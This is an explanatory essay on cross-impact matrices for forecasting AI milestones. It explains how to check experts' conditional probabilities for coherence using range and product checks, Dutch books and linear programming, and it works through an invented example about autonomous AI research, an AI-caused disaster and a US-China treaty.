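# Cross-impact matrices for AI milestones: can expert conditional probabilities be made consistent?

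## What is a cross-impact matrix, and how is one built?

Cross-impact analysis is a method for forecasting events that affect one another. An analyst lists some possible events, asks experts how likely each is by a certain date, and then how likely each would become if one of the others happened. The answers fill a square table, the cross-impact matrix. Planners have applied the method to subjects including air traffic at Paris, nuclear power and the Canadian lumber industry, according to Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), a handbook chapter by one of the method's inventors.

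AI forecasters have a similar problem. Whether governments agree to limit AI may depend on whether an accident happens first, and the chance of an accident depends on what the systems can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that forecasters organize their work around conditional questions, such as how the expected timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic scenario. Experts' answers to such questions often contradict one another. Each answer looks sensible alone, but no single assignment of probabilities to the possible futures fits them all.

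### From a card game to a table

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the cross-impact method in 1966. Gordon writes that they wanted to know whether a forecast could be based on people's views of how future events would affect one another. The Delphi technique, an earlier way of polling experts, collects forecasts in rounds and lets the experts revise them after reading one another's reasons. Critics complained that it ignored how events affect each other. Schindler's 1979 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, describes cross-impact analysis as an extension of Delphi that was supposed to fix this.

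The first version was a game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away by the thousand. According to the catalog entry for the Computer History Museum's *Future, a game of strategy, influence and chance*, the box held sixty event cards, a twenty-sided die and paper money in notes of one and five billion "future dollars". Each card named an event and its probability. A player rolled the die to settle whether the event happened, and if it did, turned the card over. On the back were the consequences: event 12 becomes 10 percent more likely, say, and event 53 becomes 15 percent less likely. Players could also spend money to promote an event they favored. By the end they had one stack of cards for what had happened and another for what had not, which together made up a scenario, meaning one complete combination of outcomes. (In Gordon's 1994 account an event happens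 when the number on the die equals or exceeds its probability. That must be a slip, since likely events would then mostly fail.)

In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed the game at the University of California, Los Angeles, so that a computer could play it many times and count how often each event occurred. They expressed the impacts as coefficients between −10 and +10. A few years later Norman Dalkey replaced these coefficients with conditional probabilities. It is hard to say what would make a score of +6 wrong, but anyone can use the rules of probability to check whether a set of conditional probabilities is possible.

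Some later methods replaced probabilities with ratings of how strongly one factor affects another. These methods are easier to use, as Roponen and Salo (2023) concede in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, but an analyst cannot use the ratings in a probabilistic risk calculation.

### Initial, conditional and joint probability

Suppose that out of 100 mornings, it rains on 30 and the bus is late on 20, counting both wet and dry mornings. The initial probability of a late bus, before we know whether it is raining, is therefore 0.20.

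Now suppose the bus is late on half of the rainy mornings. The probability of a late bus given rain, written P(late|rain), is then 0.50. This is a conditional probability. Rain and a late bus coincide on 15 of the 100 mornings, so their joint probability is 0.15, which is also what multiplication gives:

P(rain and late) = P(rain) × P(late|rain) = 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

The probability of rain given a late bus is different. Of the 20 mornings with a late bus, 15 are rainy, so P(rain|late) is 0.75. This measures how often it rains on mornings when the bus is late, and doesn't imply that a late bus causes rain.

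There are four possible kinds of morning here, and each is a scenario:

| | Bus late | Bus on time |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Dry** | 0.05 | 0.65 |

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every scenario, with none negative and a total of 1. In the bus example, every other number follows from the four scenario probabilities. A set of probabilities is consistent (or "coherent", in technical writing) if at least one joint distribution reproduces all of them. The bus figures must be consistent because they come from a single count of mornings. An expert on the year 2030 has nothing to count, so they have to supply each number by judgment.

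### Choosing and wording the events

The work begins with the event set, a short list of yes-or-no events, each with a deadline. Analysts usually read the literature and interview specialists, then merge, drop and reword the candidates. Roponen and Salo did this for a study of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces. They brought ten uncertain factors to a four-hour online workshop, where the experts decided that "progress in 3D manufacturing" was really two things, printing speed and printing cost, and left with eleven. (Their method allows more than two outcomes per factor; each had three, with probabilities for the year 2035.)

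Schindler collects the advice of several early practitioners on what belongs in the set. For Selwyn Enzer, an event should matter to the decision at hand, and its outcome should be in real doubt. It should also be specific enough that people can later establish whether it occurred. Two other developers, Mitchell and Tydeman, add rules of wording:

- one event at a time, never "A, B and C occur";
- a threshold where possible, so "costs rise more than 20 percent in real terms" and not "costs rise significantly";
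- no built-in causes, as in "A occurs because of B", unless the cause is part of what the study is about.

These rules are easy to break. One event in Gordon's own teaching example, on the chemical industry, is that increased government intervention in innovation "results from demands for consumer protection and pollution control". "Increased" has no threshold. The definition also includes a cause, so if governments intervened for another reason, such as national security, it would be unclear whether the event had happened.

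Deadlines need the same care, because an event that is unlikely by 2030 may be likely by 2040. In the chemical example, Gordon lists the probabilities for the year 2000, but the matrix is headed 1985.

If the analyst leaves an event off the list, no later calculation on the matrix can recover its effects. Suppose a list about AI omits a war that cuts off the supply of computer chips. The experts may have had such a war in mind when they gave their initial probabilities, but the matrix has no row for it, so nobody can assume that the war happens and read off what follows. A longer list soon becomes unmanageable, so most analysts choose the events that seem most important and accept that the set is incomplete.

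### Asking for the numbers

The next step is to collect initial probabilities from one expert or, more often, a group. Gordon describes two ways to ask for them. In the first studies, the experts judged each event as though none of the others had occurred, and the calculation then added the events' influences on each other. In the second way, which he calls more elegant, the experts allow from the start for the chance that the other events happen, just as the 0.20 for the bus allows for rain. The initial and conditional probabilities apply to the same range of futures only in this second version, so only there does it make sense to test them against each other.

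Then, for every ordered pair of events, the analyst estimates how likely the second is if the first occurs. In Gordon's chemical example, more government intervention has an initial probability of 0.20. Gordon raises this to 0.30 if the use of plastics grows sixfold, reasoning that more plastic would bring more demand for pollution control. The reverse effect is recorded in a separate cell. If governments intervene more, the probability of sixfold growth in plastics falls from 0.15 to 0.10.

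A matrix of n events requires n² − n conditional questions, because each event needs a question about each of the other n − 1. Ten events require 90 questions, and forty require 1,560. Gordon puts most studies between those two sizes. At a minute per answer, an expert would need 26 hours for forty events, and answers may take longer than that. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), specialists needed about two months, with a two-hour interview every other week, to supply the conditional probabilities for one part of a medical decision model, even though they had been told that rough figures would do. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries that developers of very general AI systems could use, warns that collecting and analyzing the answers for a cross-impact study can take several months.

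Roponen and Salo shortened the job by letting their experts answer on a scale from −3 to 3, which the analysts then converted into changes in probability, and skip any pair of factors that seemed to have little bearing on each other. Other designs lengthen it. In SMIC, a French variant from 1974, experts also estimate how likely each event is if the other does *not* happen, which doubles the number of conditional questions.

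Even so, asking about pairs is far less work than asking about whole futures. A set of n yes-or-no events has 2ⁿ possible scenarios, so ten events have 1,024 and forty have more than a trillion. Conditional questions may also be easier to think about. Roponen and Salo explain that someone giving an initial probability has to average implicitly over everything else that might happen, while a conditional question specifies at least one of those things. That sounds right, but Gordon, who had more reason than most to believe it, says it is unproved that conditional answers are more accurate.

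### A three-event example

A small matrix is enough to show the method at work on AI. Its three events all have the same deadline, the end of 2030:

- **R**: a leading laboratory's AI research runs without human direction.
- **D**: an AI system acting without instruction causes over $10 billion of damage.
- **T**: the United States and China sign a binding limit on frontier training, the training of the most capable new AI models.

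R is a capability milestone, in which AI systems become able to do something specified. T is a governance milestone, in which a government, company or international body adopts a specified measure on AI. D is an accident. A real study would need tighter wording, especially for R. Its designers would have to decide which laboratories count as leading, and whether a manager who approves the budget is giving direction.

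Suppose one expert fills in the table. Both the expert and the numbers are invented, and none of them is a forecast.

| | Probability of R | Probability of D | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **If R happens** | – | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| **If D happens** | 0.80 | – | 0.60 |
| **If T happens** | 0.70 | 0.70 | – |

Each row below the first assumes that one event happens. The 0.15, for example, is P(T|R), the probability of the treaty given self-running research.

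The expert could defend every entry. R gets 0.60 because laboratories have strong commercial reasons to hand research over to their systems and about four years to do so. It isn't higher because people may want to keep choosing the direction of research. Companies are giving AI systems more freedom to act, but $10 billion is a high threshold and investigators would have to show that nobody had told the system to act as it did, so D gets 0.40.

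The 0.20 for T fits the diplomatic news of late 2026. At a November meeting in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments have reportedly reached two agreements on AI, but neither limits training. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, at a summit that otherwise brought no major breakthrough, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). After Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

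If R happens, the expert raises D from 0.40 to 0.50, because research systems that direct their own work have more opportunities to do harm and fewer people watching them. The increase is modest because a laboratory can still keep those systems away from the outside world. The expert lowers T to 0.15, because a country whose laboratory has achieved R may believe it is winning and would then have less reason to accept a limit.

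If D happens, the probability of T jumps to 0.60. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that worry about catastrophic risk had already put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, and an actual, costly catastrophe should put much more pressure on the two leaders. The probability of R rises to 0.80, because damage of this size would suggest that AI systems are very capable and that companies are willing to let them run unattended, including in research.

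If T happens, the expert suspects that something frightened both governments into signing. A disaster is the most likely cause, so the expert raises the probability of D to 0.70. A laboratory that no longer needed people to direct its research might also have frightened them, so the expert raises the probability of R to 0.70 as well.

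## How can a set of probabilities be shown to be impossible?

The expert in the example had a reason for each of the nine numbers in the table, but the numbers can't all be right, because no joint distribution over the eight scenarios reproduces them. We can show this with some multiplication, without waiting until 2030.

An analyst can use three tests. The range check compares a single conditional probability with the initial probabilities of the two events it involves. The product check compares the two conditional probabilities for the same pair of events. The full test checks whether any joint distribution fits all the answers at once.

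The problem is much older than cross-impact analysis. In 1854, the mathematician George Boole wrote that probability theory might be defined as finding the probability of one event from the known probabilities of others (Finger, *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, 2019). A first step is to check that the known probabilities are compatible with each other. Boole called the constraints they must satisfy "conditions of possible experience" (*Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, 2020).

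### The range check

Gordon explains this check with two events, A and B, whose initial probabilities are 0.50 and 0.60. Out of 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60. Those add up to 110, so A and B must happen together in at least 10 futures. They can't happen together in more than 50, because A happens only 50 times. So A happens in 10 to 50 of the 60 futures with B, and P(A|B) must lie between 0.17 and 0.83. An expert who gives these two initial probabilities can't consistently believe that B rules out A.

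The same reasoning works for any two events:

(P(A) − 1 + P(B)) / P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

If the left side is negative, the minimum is 0. If the right side is above 1, the maximum is 1. For the six conditional probabilities in the AI example, where R is self-running research, D the $10 billion disaster and T the treaty, the limits are these:

| | Minimum | Maximum | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
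| **P(D\|R)** | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| **P(T\|R)** | 0 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| **P(R\|D)** | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| **P(T\|D)** | 0 | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| **P(R\|T)** | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| **P(D\|T)** | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

Only P(T|D) fails. The expert expects a disaster in 40 out of 100 futures and a treaty in 60 percent of those, which makes 24 futures with both. But the expert's initial probability of a treaty is 20 percent, so only 20 futures can have a treaty, with or without a disaster.

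The expert based the 0.20 on the diplomatic news of late 2026, and got the 0.60 by imagining the two leaders after a catastrophe. But the initial probability of a treaty should already allow for the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 0.40, and the chance of a treaty after a catastrophe at 0.60, has to give the treaty an initial probability of at least 0.24 (0.40 × 0.60).

The range check is also easy to pass. For three of the six answers in the table, any number from 0 to 1 would pass. The maximum is below 1 only when A is less likely than B, and the minimum is above 0 only when the two initial probabilities add up to more than 1.

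### A sure loss

The traditional reason for an expert to care about exceeding a limit by 0.10 involves money. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probabilities as the prices at which they would bet. Someone who gives the treaty a probability of 0.20 should regard 20 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the treaty is signed.

The expert's answers also fix a price for a ticket on "D and T", which pays $1 only if there is both a disaster and a treaty. The price is 0.40 × 0.60, or 24 cents. Two ordinary bets produce the same result as this ticket:

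- The expert stakes 24 cents on D, which at a price of 0.40 returns 60 cents if D happens.
- The expert also pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on T, on the understanding that the seller refunds the money if D does not happen.

If there is no disaster, the expert loses 24 cents. If there is a disaster but no treaty, they gain 36 cents on the first bet and lose 60 on the second, for the same 24-cent loss. If both happen, they gain 36 cents on the first bet and 40 on the second, or 76 in total. These are the same results as buying a "D and T" ticket for 24 cents.

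Suppose the expert buys a ticket on "D and T" for 24 cents and sells a ticket on T for 20 cents. Both trades are fair by the expert's own probabilities.

| | "D and T" bought for $0.24 | T sold for $0.20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disaster and treaty** | +0.76 | −0.80 | −0.04 |
| **Treaty, no disaster** | −0.24 | −0.80 | −1.04 |
| **No treaty** | −0.24 | +0.20 | −0.04 |

A ticket on T pays out whenever a ticket on "D and T" does, and sometimes when that ticket doesn't, so it can't be worth less. The expert has priced it lower and so loses at least 4 cents whatever happens.

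Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet has an expected value of zero at the person's own odds, yet together the bets guarantee a loss. The technical term "coherent" comes from de Finetti, who called probabilities "incoherent" if they were open to a Dutch book and "coherent" otherwise.

An expert may reply that they would never accept these bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only some versions of the argument assume that people would. Whether the expert would accept them matters little for a forecast, because the bets show that the expert has put two incompatible values on the same future, and a planner will make different decisions depending on which value they use.

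### The product check

There are two ways to calculate the joint probability of A and B. One starts from A and the other from B, and they have to agree:

P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B)

For the rain and the late bus, 0.30 × 0.50 and 0.20 × 0.75 both come to 0.15. The expert's three pairs do worse:

| Pair | Starting from the first event | Starting from the second event |
|---|---|---|
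| **R and D** | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 |
| **R and T** | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 |
| **D and T** | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 |

All three pairs fail, although five of the six conditional probabilities passed the range check. The two products for R and D are close, and would have been equal if P(R|D) had been 0.75 instead of 0.80. The products for D and T are far apart. Even if P(T|D) were lowered to its maximum of 0.50, the first product would be 0.20 and the second 0.14.

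The failure of R and T is more interesting, because the expert's two answers point in opposite directions. If R happens, the treaty becomes less likely (0.15, down from 0.20). If the treaty happens, R becomes more likely (0.70, up from 0.60). No joint distribution allows this. Dividing both sides of the product equation by P(A) × P(B) gives:

P(B|A) / P(B) = P(A|B) / P(A)

So if A raises the probability of B by any factor, B must raise the probability of A by the same factor. In the bus example, rain raises the probability of a late bus from 0.20 to 0.50, and a late bus raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.75, both by a factor of 2.5.

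The expert's reasons conflict too. R makes a treaty less likely if it leaves one country feeling ahead, and more likely if it frightens both governments. Both effects could be real, but one of them has to be stronger, and the expert has given a different answer each time. (Some developers of the method would reply that these answers describe what one event does to a later one and were never conditional probabilities.)

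Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) rely on this symmetry in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*. They define a cross-impact as the ratio above and ask experts how many times more likely one outcome becomes if the other occurs. The same answer applies in both directions, so an expert has half as many questions to answer and cannot give contradictory answers for the two directions.

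An analyst needs both checks because a pair can pass the product check and still fail the range check. Suppose two events each have an initial probability of 0.80, and the expert puts each at 0.50 if the other happens. Both products are 0.40, so the pair passes the product check. But two events that each happen in 80 futures out of 100 must happen together in at least 60, so a joint probability of 0.40 is impossible.

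### Why pairs are not enough

With only two events, if the numbers pass both the range check and the product check, an analyst can fill in the four scenarios, as in the table of rain and buses. With three events, the numbers can pass both checks and still be impossible.

Suppose an expert gives events A, B and C an initial probability of 0.50 each. The expert thinks they tend to exclude one another, and so lowers each to 0.20 if either of the others happens. The range check allows any conditional probability from 0 to 1 here, and multiplying one event's initial probability by the other's conditional probability gives 0.10 in either order, so every pair passes.

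Out of 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50. B also happens in 50, but only 10 of these include A, so the other 40 must be among the 50 futures without A. The same is true of C. B and C therefore each happen in 40 of the same 50 futures, so they must happen together in at least 30. The expert's estimates allow them to happen together in only 10, so the estimates cannot all hold.

How high would the conditional probabilities have to be? In any one future, count the events that happen and subtract the number of pairs that happen together. If no event happens the result is 0, and if one happens it is 1. With two events it is 2 − 1 = 1, and with three it is 3 − 3 = 0. Since the result is never more than 1, its average over all futures can't be either:

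P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) ≤ 1

The expert's numbers give 1.50 − 0.30 = 1.20, which exceeds the limit of 1. If every conditional probability is c, each joint probability is 0.50c, and the condition becomes 1.50 − 1.50c ≤ 1. So c must be at least 1/3, which means that three events with even odds cannot all be mutually exclusive, though two can. A joint distribution does exist when c is exactly 1/3. It assigns a probability of 1/6 to each of the six scenarios in which one or two of the events happen, and zero to the scenarios in which none or all three happen.

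*The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities* (Szabó, 2007) lists this inequality as one of four that apply to three events, in addition to the limits for pairs. Physicists know them because certain measurements on pairs of particles violate similar inequalities for four events. Szabó concludes that the quantum probabilities for those measurements cannot be the frequencies of any set of events.

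The same contradiction can appear in data. In an example from Finger, a doctor suspects that everyone with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60 percent of patients. The figures for any two of the genes are consistent with this hypothesis, but the figures for all three are not, because 100 patients with at least two genes each would have at least 200 in total, and three genes found in 60 patients each make only 180.

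### The full test

Inequalities like these multiply quickly as events are added, so for a larger matrix it is easier to look for a joint distribution directly. The unknowns are the probabilities of the 2ⁿ scenarios. For R, D and T there are eight of them, and they have to meet these conditions:

- None of the eight is negative, and together they sum to 1.
- The four scenarios that include R sum to 0.60, the four that include D to 0.40, and the four that include T to 0.20.
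- The two scenarios that include both R and D sum to 0.50 times the total for R, because P(D|R) is 0.50. The other five conditional probabilities give similar equations.

Every condition is a sum of the unknown scenario probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number, so the problem is a linear program that standard software can solve. The software either finds scenario probabilities that meet every condition or proves that none exist. In the AI example it would find none, because one equation requires the probabilities of the scenarios with both R and D to total 0.30 and another requires them to total 0.32.

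De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is free of Dutch books exactly when some joint distribution reproduces it, a result that Finger restates for this kind of problem. So whenever the software finds no solution, some set of bets loses the expert money in every scenario. For A, B and C, the expert buys a ticket on each event for 50 cents and sells a ticket on each pair for 10 cents. These bets cost $1.20 overall and never pay back more than $1, by the counting argument above.

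An analyst can also run the program before asking a question, to find out which answers are still possible. Salo and colleagues recommend doing this throughout the interview. Once the expert had said 0.20 for A with B and for A with C, the program would have shown that P(C|B) must be at least 0.60. They warn that without such guidance, a series of answers may fit no distribution, and it can be hard to tell which earlier answer is most responsible for the inconsistency.

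A computer can easily handle every scenario for ten events, but forty events have too many scenarios to list. However, Finger explains that if any joint distribution fits k stated probabilities, then one exists that gives nonzero probability to at most k + 1 scenarios. For forty events, k is 820 (forty initial probabilities and 780 joint ones), so 821 scenarios are enough.

Finding the right 821 scenarios is the hard part. A technique called column generation starts with a few scenarios and keeps adding one that would improve the fit, until the fit is perfect or no scenario would improve it. This often works well, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Computer scientists call the general problem probabilistic satisfiability. It is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one in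 decades. *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* cites the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky's result that the version with pairs of events is also NP-complete. A spreadsheet can still do the pair checks immediately, since forty events need only 780 comparisons of products.

### Gordon's own tables

In the handbook chapter that taught many people the method, Gordon derives and applies the range check but not the product check. Recalculating the chapter's two sample matrices is instructive.

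The smaller one has four unnamed events with initial probabilities of 0.25, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.50. All twelve conditional probabilities lie within their limits. All six pairs fail the product check:

| Events | Joint probability, starting from the first | Joint probability, starting from the second | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | 0.125 | 0.240 | Both up |
| **1 and 3** | 0.213 | 0.113 | Opposite |
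| **1 and 4** | 0.100 | 0.125 | Down one way, no change the other |
| **2 and 3** | 0.240 | 0.375 | Opposite |
| **2 and 4** | 0.220 | 0.350 | Both up |
| **3 and 4** | 0.450 | 0.275 | Opposite |

The other matrix is the chemical-industry example. All twenty of its conditional probabilities pass the range check, which is unsurprising because no initial probability is above 0.25, so every minimum is 0. Eight of the ten pairs fail the product check. In the two that pass, the table records no effect in either direction.

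The largest disagreement is between event 3, that computers take over much of chemical research, and event 5, that conventional research brings declining returns. If event 3 happens, the probability of event 5 falls from 0.20 to 0.05, which gives a joint probability of 0.0125. If event 5 happens, the probability of event 3 rises from 0.25 to 0.50, which gives a joint probability of 0.10, eight times as much. Gordon gives no reasons for these entries, but declining returns could push companies toward computers, which could then relieve the pressure on conventional research. These causal effects are plausible, but the two entries can't both be conditional probabilities because they imply different values for the same joint probability.

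Gordon's simulation does not reveal the problem with this matrix, because it runs whether or not the numbers are consistent. It works much like the original card game, taking the events in random order. When he makes event 3 certain, the simulation gives event 5 a probability of 0.13, although the probability in the matrix for that case is 0.05. The 0.13 is about halfway between 0.05 and the initial 0.20, as one would expect if the simulation reaches event 5 before event 3 in half of the runs.

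These teaching examples used made-up numbers, so they are not evidence of how often real experts contradict themselves. But they show how wrong a matrix can be and still pass the only check many readers of the chapter would have known.

### Why failure is normal

A matrix of n events contains n² answers, counting the initial probabilities. Given the initial probabilities, both conditional probabilities for a pair of events determine the same joint probability, so each pair adds only one independent quantity. The matrix therefore has n(n + 1)/2 independent quantities. Each remaining answer is redundant and adds an equality that the expert has to satisfy.

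| Events | Answers | Independent quantities | Equalities to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| **10** | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| **40** | 1,600 | 820 | 780 |

Schindler reports that Jackson and Lawton, in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (1976), similarly observed that an analyst could derive half of the matrix entries from the other half. SMIC adds more redundancy by also asking what follows if an event does not happen. With ten events, an expert gives 190 answers that express only 55 independent quantities.

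An expert is unlikely to satisfy 45 equalities by judgment alone, if only because people answer in round numbers. Suppose the AI expert rounds everything to the nearest 0.05. Before rounding, the two products for R and D, 0.30 and 0.32, could have been anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.33 and from 0.29 to 0.35, so rounding could explain the difference. It could also just barely explain why P(T|D) fails the range check, since 0.225 divided by 0.375 is 0.60. But it can't explain the other two product failures. For D and T, one product would be at least 0.21 and the other at most 0.17. A sensible analyst therefore allows some tolerance and worries more about large gaps and opposite directions.

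Engineers who deliberately ask for redundant probabilities have had the same experience. Celeux, Corset and colleagues (2009), in *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions*, modeled how equipment in nuclear plants wears out. They asked specialists for the overall probability of each problem and its probability under various conditions, so that they could check one against the other. They write that in practice the equations relating the two are "never exactly verified". In one of their illustrations, the stated overall probability is 0.25, while the conditional answers imply about 0.18.

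Schindler found worse inconsistencies when he tested a version of cross-impact analysis on an imaginary crisis in South Asia. Ten respondents each answered 75 questions about six events, such as a Soviet naval build-up in the Indian Ocean. When he averaged their answers, all fifteen pairs of events were inconsistent. He calculated eight probabilities from each pair, and in twelve pairs more than half of them were impossible, for instance because they were negative. This was one small trial, and its questions also asked which event would come first, so it does not measure how often an ordinary matrix fails. Schindler partly blamed the questionnaire, which was monotonous, and suspected that respondents had lost track of their earlier answers.

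Jackson and Lawton set out the requirements that an admissible set of probabilities must meet, and concluded that the method had too many probability problems to serve as a quantitative technique as it stood. They still recommended it for promoting discussion, and thought some of its results could be a rough guide. Gordon also values the discussion, and counts what people learn from a failed check among the main benefits of the exercise. In the example, probabilities of 0.40 for the disaster, 0.20 for the treaty and 0.60 for the treaty given the disaster cannot all be right, but the expert still has to decide whether the first or third is too high or the second is too low.

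## What does an expert assume when told that an event has happened?

The AI expert said that self-running research (R) makes the treaty (T) less likely, but that the treaty makes self-running research more likely. The expert wasn't necessarily careless, because a question like "How likely is R if T happens?" has several reasonable meanings, and the expert may have used a different one in each row of the table.

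### Judged alone or with everything considered

The initial probabilities are already ambiguous, because experts can judge each event alone, as in the first studies that Gordon describes, or allow for the other events from the start. The two approaches can give very different answers. The overall probability of a late bus is 0.20, but the bus is late on only 5 of the 70 dry mornings, so someone who assumes no rain should say 0.07.

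The expert's 0.20 for the treaty may have been an isolated judgment of this kind. It came from the diplomatic news of late 2026, when no AI system had caused a $10 billion disaster. If 0.20 is the chance of a treaty without a disaster, the chance after a disaster can easily be 0.60. Gordon gives the equation that combines them:

P(T) = P(D) × P(T|D) + P(not D) × P(T|not D) = 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.36

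With an overall probability of 0.36, the range check allows P(T|D) to be as high as 0.90, and the expert's 0.60 passes. If the expert insists that 0.20 is the overall probability, the same equation makes P(T|not D) equal to −0.07, which is the failed range check in another form. (A fully isolated judgment would set R aside as well. I leave it out of the arithmetic only for brevity.)

Gordon's instructions for the simulation mix the two kinds of estimate. The simulation adjusts isolated estimates for the other events, but he also uses the equation above to calculate an event's probability when another event doesn't happen, and that equation holds only for overall probabilities. Suppose the chance of a treaty is 0.20 without a disaster and 0.40 with one. The overall chance should then be 0.28. An analyst who enters 0.20 as P(T) gets 0.07 for P(T|not D), and the average over all futures is 0.20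 again, so the adjustment has no net effect.

The opposite mistake is to adjust estimates that don't need it. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation* compares two techniques for revising initial probabilities and examines how the revisions change the ranking of events. Revision makes sense if the experts ignored the other events when they gave their initial probabilities, but it counts the same influences twice if they had already allowed for them.

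### Learning that it happened or making it happen

When we learn that the bus is late, the probability of rain rises from 0.30 to 0.75, because rain tends to make buses late. If we know that the bus is late because a prankster held it at the depot, the probability of rain stays at 0.30. Statisticians call the prankster's action an intervention.

Roponen and Salo give the example of a building with two fire alarms, one that detects heat and one that detects smoke. Neither alarm sets off the other, but someone who hears one should expect to hear the other, because a fire would trigger both. Someone who sets off one alarm by pressing its test button should not expect to hear the other.

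The expert switched between these two ways of thinking, so each answer is reasonable but they answer different questions. For P(T|R), the expert considered what self-running research would cause. It would leave one country feeling ahead and less willing to accept a limit, so the expert answered 0.15. For P(R|T), the expert considered what a treaty would be a sign of. Governments are most likely to sign when AI has become powerful enough to frighten them, so the expert answered 0.70. The expert never supposed that a limit on training would speed up the automation of research.

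The 0.15 probability of a treaty given R also seems to cover only R's direct effect on the treaty. Out of 100 futures with R, the expert expects a disaster in 50 and a treaty in 15. Even if all 15 treaties came in futures with a disaster, only 30 percent of those futures would have a treaty, compared with the 60 percent the expert gave for disasters in general. The expert probably forgot that R also makes a disaster more likely, which would push governments toward signing.

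In some versions of the method, experts estimate only the direct effect of one event on another. *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (Panula-Ontto, 2016) takes direct interactions as input and computes the indirect ones, which can run through long chains of events. A conditional probability must account for every route from one event to the other, as well as any causes they share. An expert who gives direct effects when the analyst wants conditional probabilities will therefore produce contradictions, however carefully the expert thinks.

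### Which event comes first?

Gordon's standard question is "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" The word "new" suggests that m has just happened and n is still undecided. But R and T share a deadline at the end of 2030, and either could come first. An early treaty could delay self-running research, and an early breakthrough in that research could frighten governments into a treaty.

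Here is one way that 100 futures could divide, again with invented numbers:

| What happens by the end of 2030 | Futures |
|---|---|
| **R, then T** | 12 |
| **T, then R** | 2 |
| **T only** | 6 |
| **R only** | 46 |
| **Neither** | 34 |

R happens in 60 of these futures and T in 20, as the expert said. Both happen in 14. So P(R|T) is 14/20, or 0.70, which is the expert's answer. P(T|R) is 14/60, or 0.23, slightly above the initial 0.20. The numbers pass the product check, and each event makes the other 1.17 times as likely.

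The treaty comes first in 8 of the futures, and R follows in 2 of those, a probability of 0.25. Someone who learns that the governments signed before R had happened should therefore lower the probability of R from 0.60 to 0.25, but someone who learns only that they signed by the deadline should raise it to 0.70, because R came first in most futures with a treaty.

Even the 0.25 may not measure the treaty's effect. Governments might be most willing to sign early when self-running research looks far off, since they would be giving up less. In that case, some of the 6 futures with only a treaty would not have had R even without the treaty. To judge the treaty's effect, the expert has to compare the same world with and without it, which counts of futures don't allow.

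Forecasters noticed the problem of order early. Amara's *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* (1972) proposed a calculus for "sequence-dependent events". Another solution, which Roponen and Salo's method allows, is to make the date part of the outcome. R, D and T could each happen by the end of 2028, in 2029 or 2030, or not by the deadline. This separates an early treaty from a late one, though two events in the same period could still come in either order. It also raises the number of scenarios from 8 to 27 and gives the experts more questions to answer.

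### Should an impact be the same in both directions?

The method's developers disagree about what an impact is. Gordon describes one event's occurrence as causing another's odds to change. *A Cross-Impact Gaming Approach to Global Modeling*, a 1977 working paper, defines cross impacts as "effects of events on the probability of other event occurrences", and counts the players' own moves, which are interventions, among the events. Roponen and Salo also attribute the causal view to Helmer, who invented the method with Gordon.

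Murray Turoff, another early developer, belongs there too, although his question sounds like one about evidence. In his approach, the analyst asks a participant to treat one event's outcome as certain and infers causal relationships from the answers (Turoff and Bañuls, 2011, *Major Extension to Cross-Impact Analysis*). Schindler discusses Turoff's method under the heading "assumed consistency".

If impacts are causal, they can differ in each direction. Adding rabbits increases the number of foxes, but adding foxes reduces the number of rabbits. Similarly, an expert could say without error that R would make a treaty more likely and that a treaty would make R less likely. The two answers would describe different interventions, so their products need not match.

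But an analyst who accepts this can no longer treat the answers as conditional probabilities. Multiplying P(R) by the effect of R on T does not generally give the probability that both happen. The range check is no longer justified either, because it is based on how often two events happen together when nobody forces either of them. Gordon describes impacts in causal language and then applies the range check to them. Jackson and Lawton already distinguished "simple conditional probabilities" from "impacts" in 1976.

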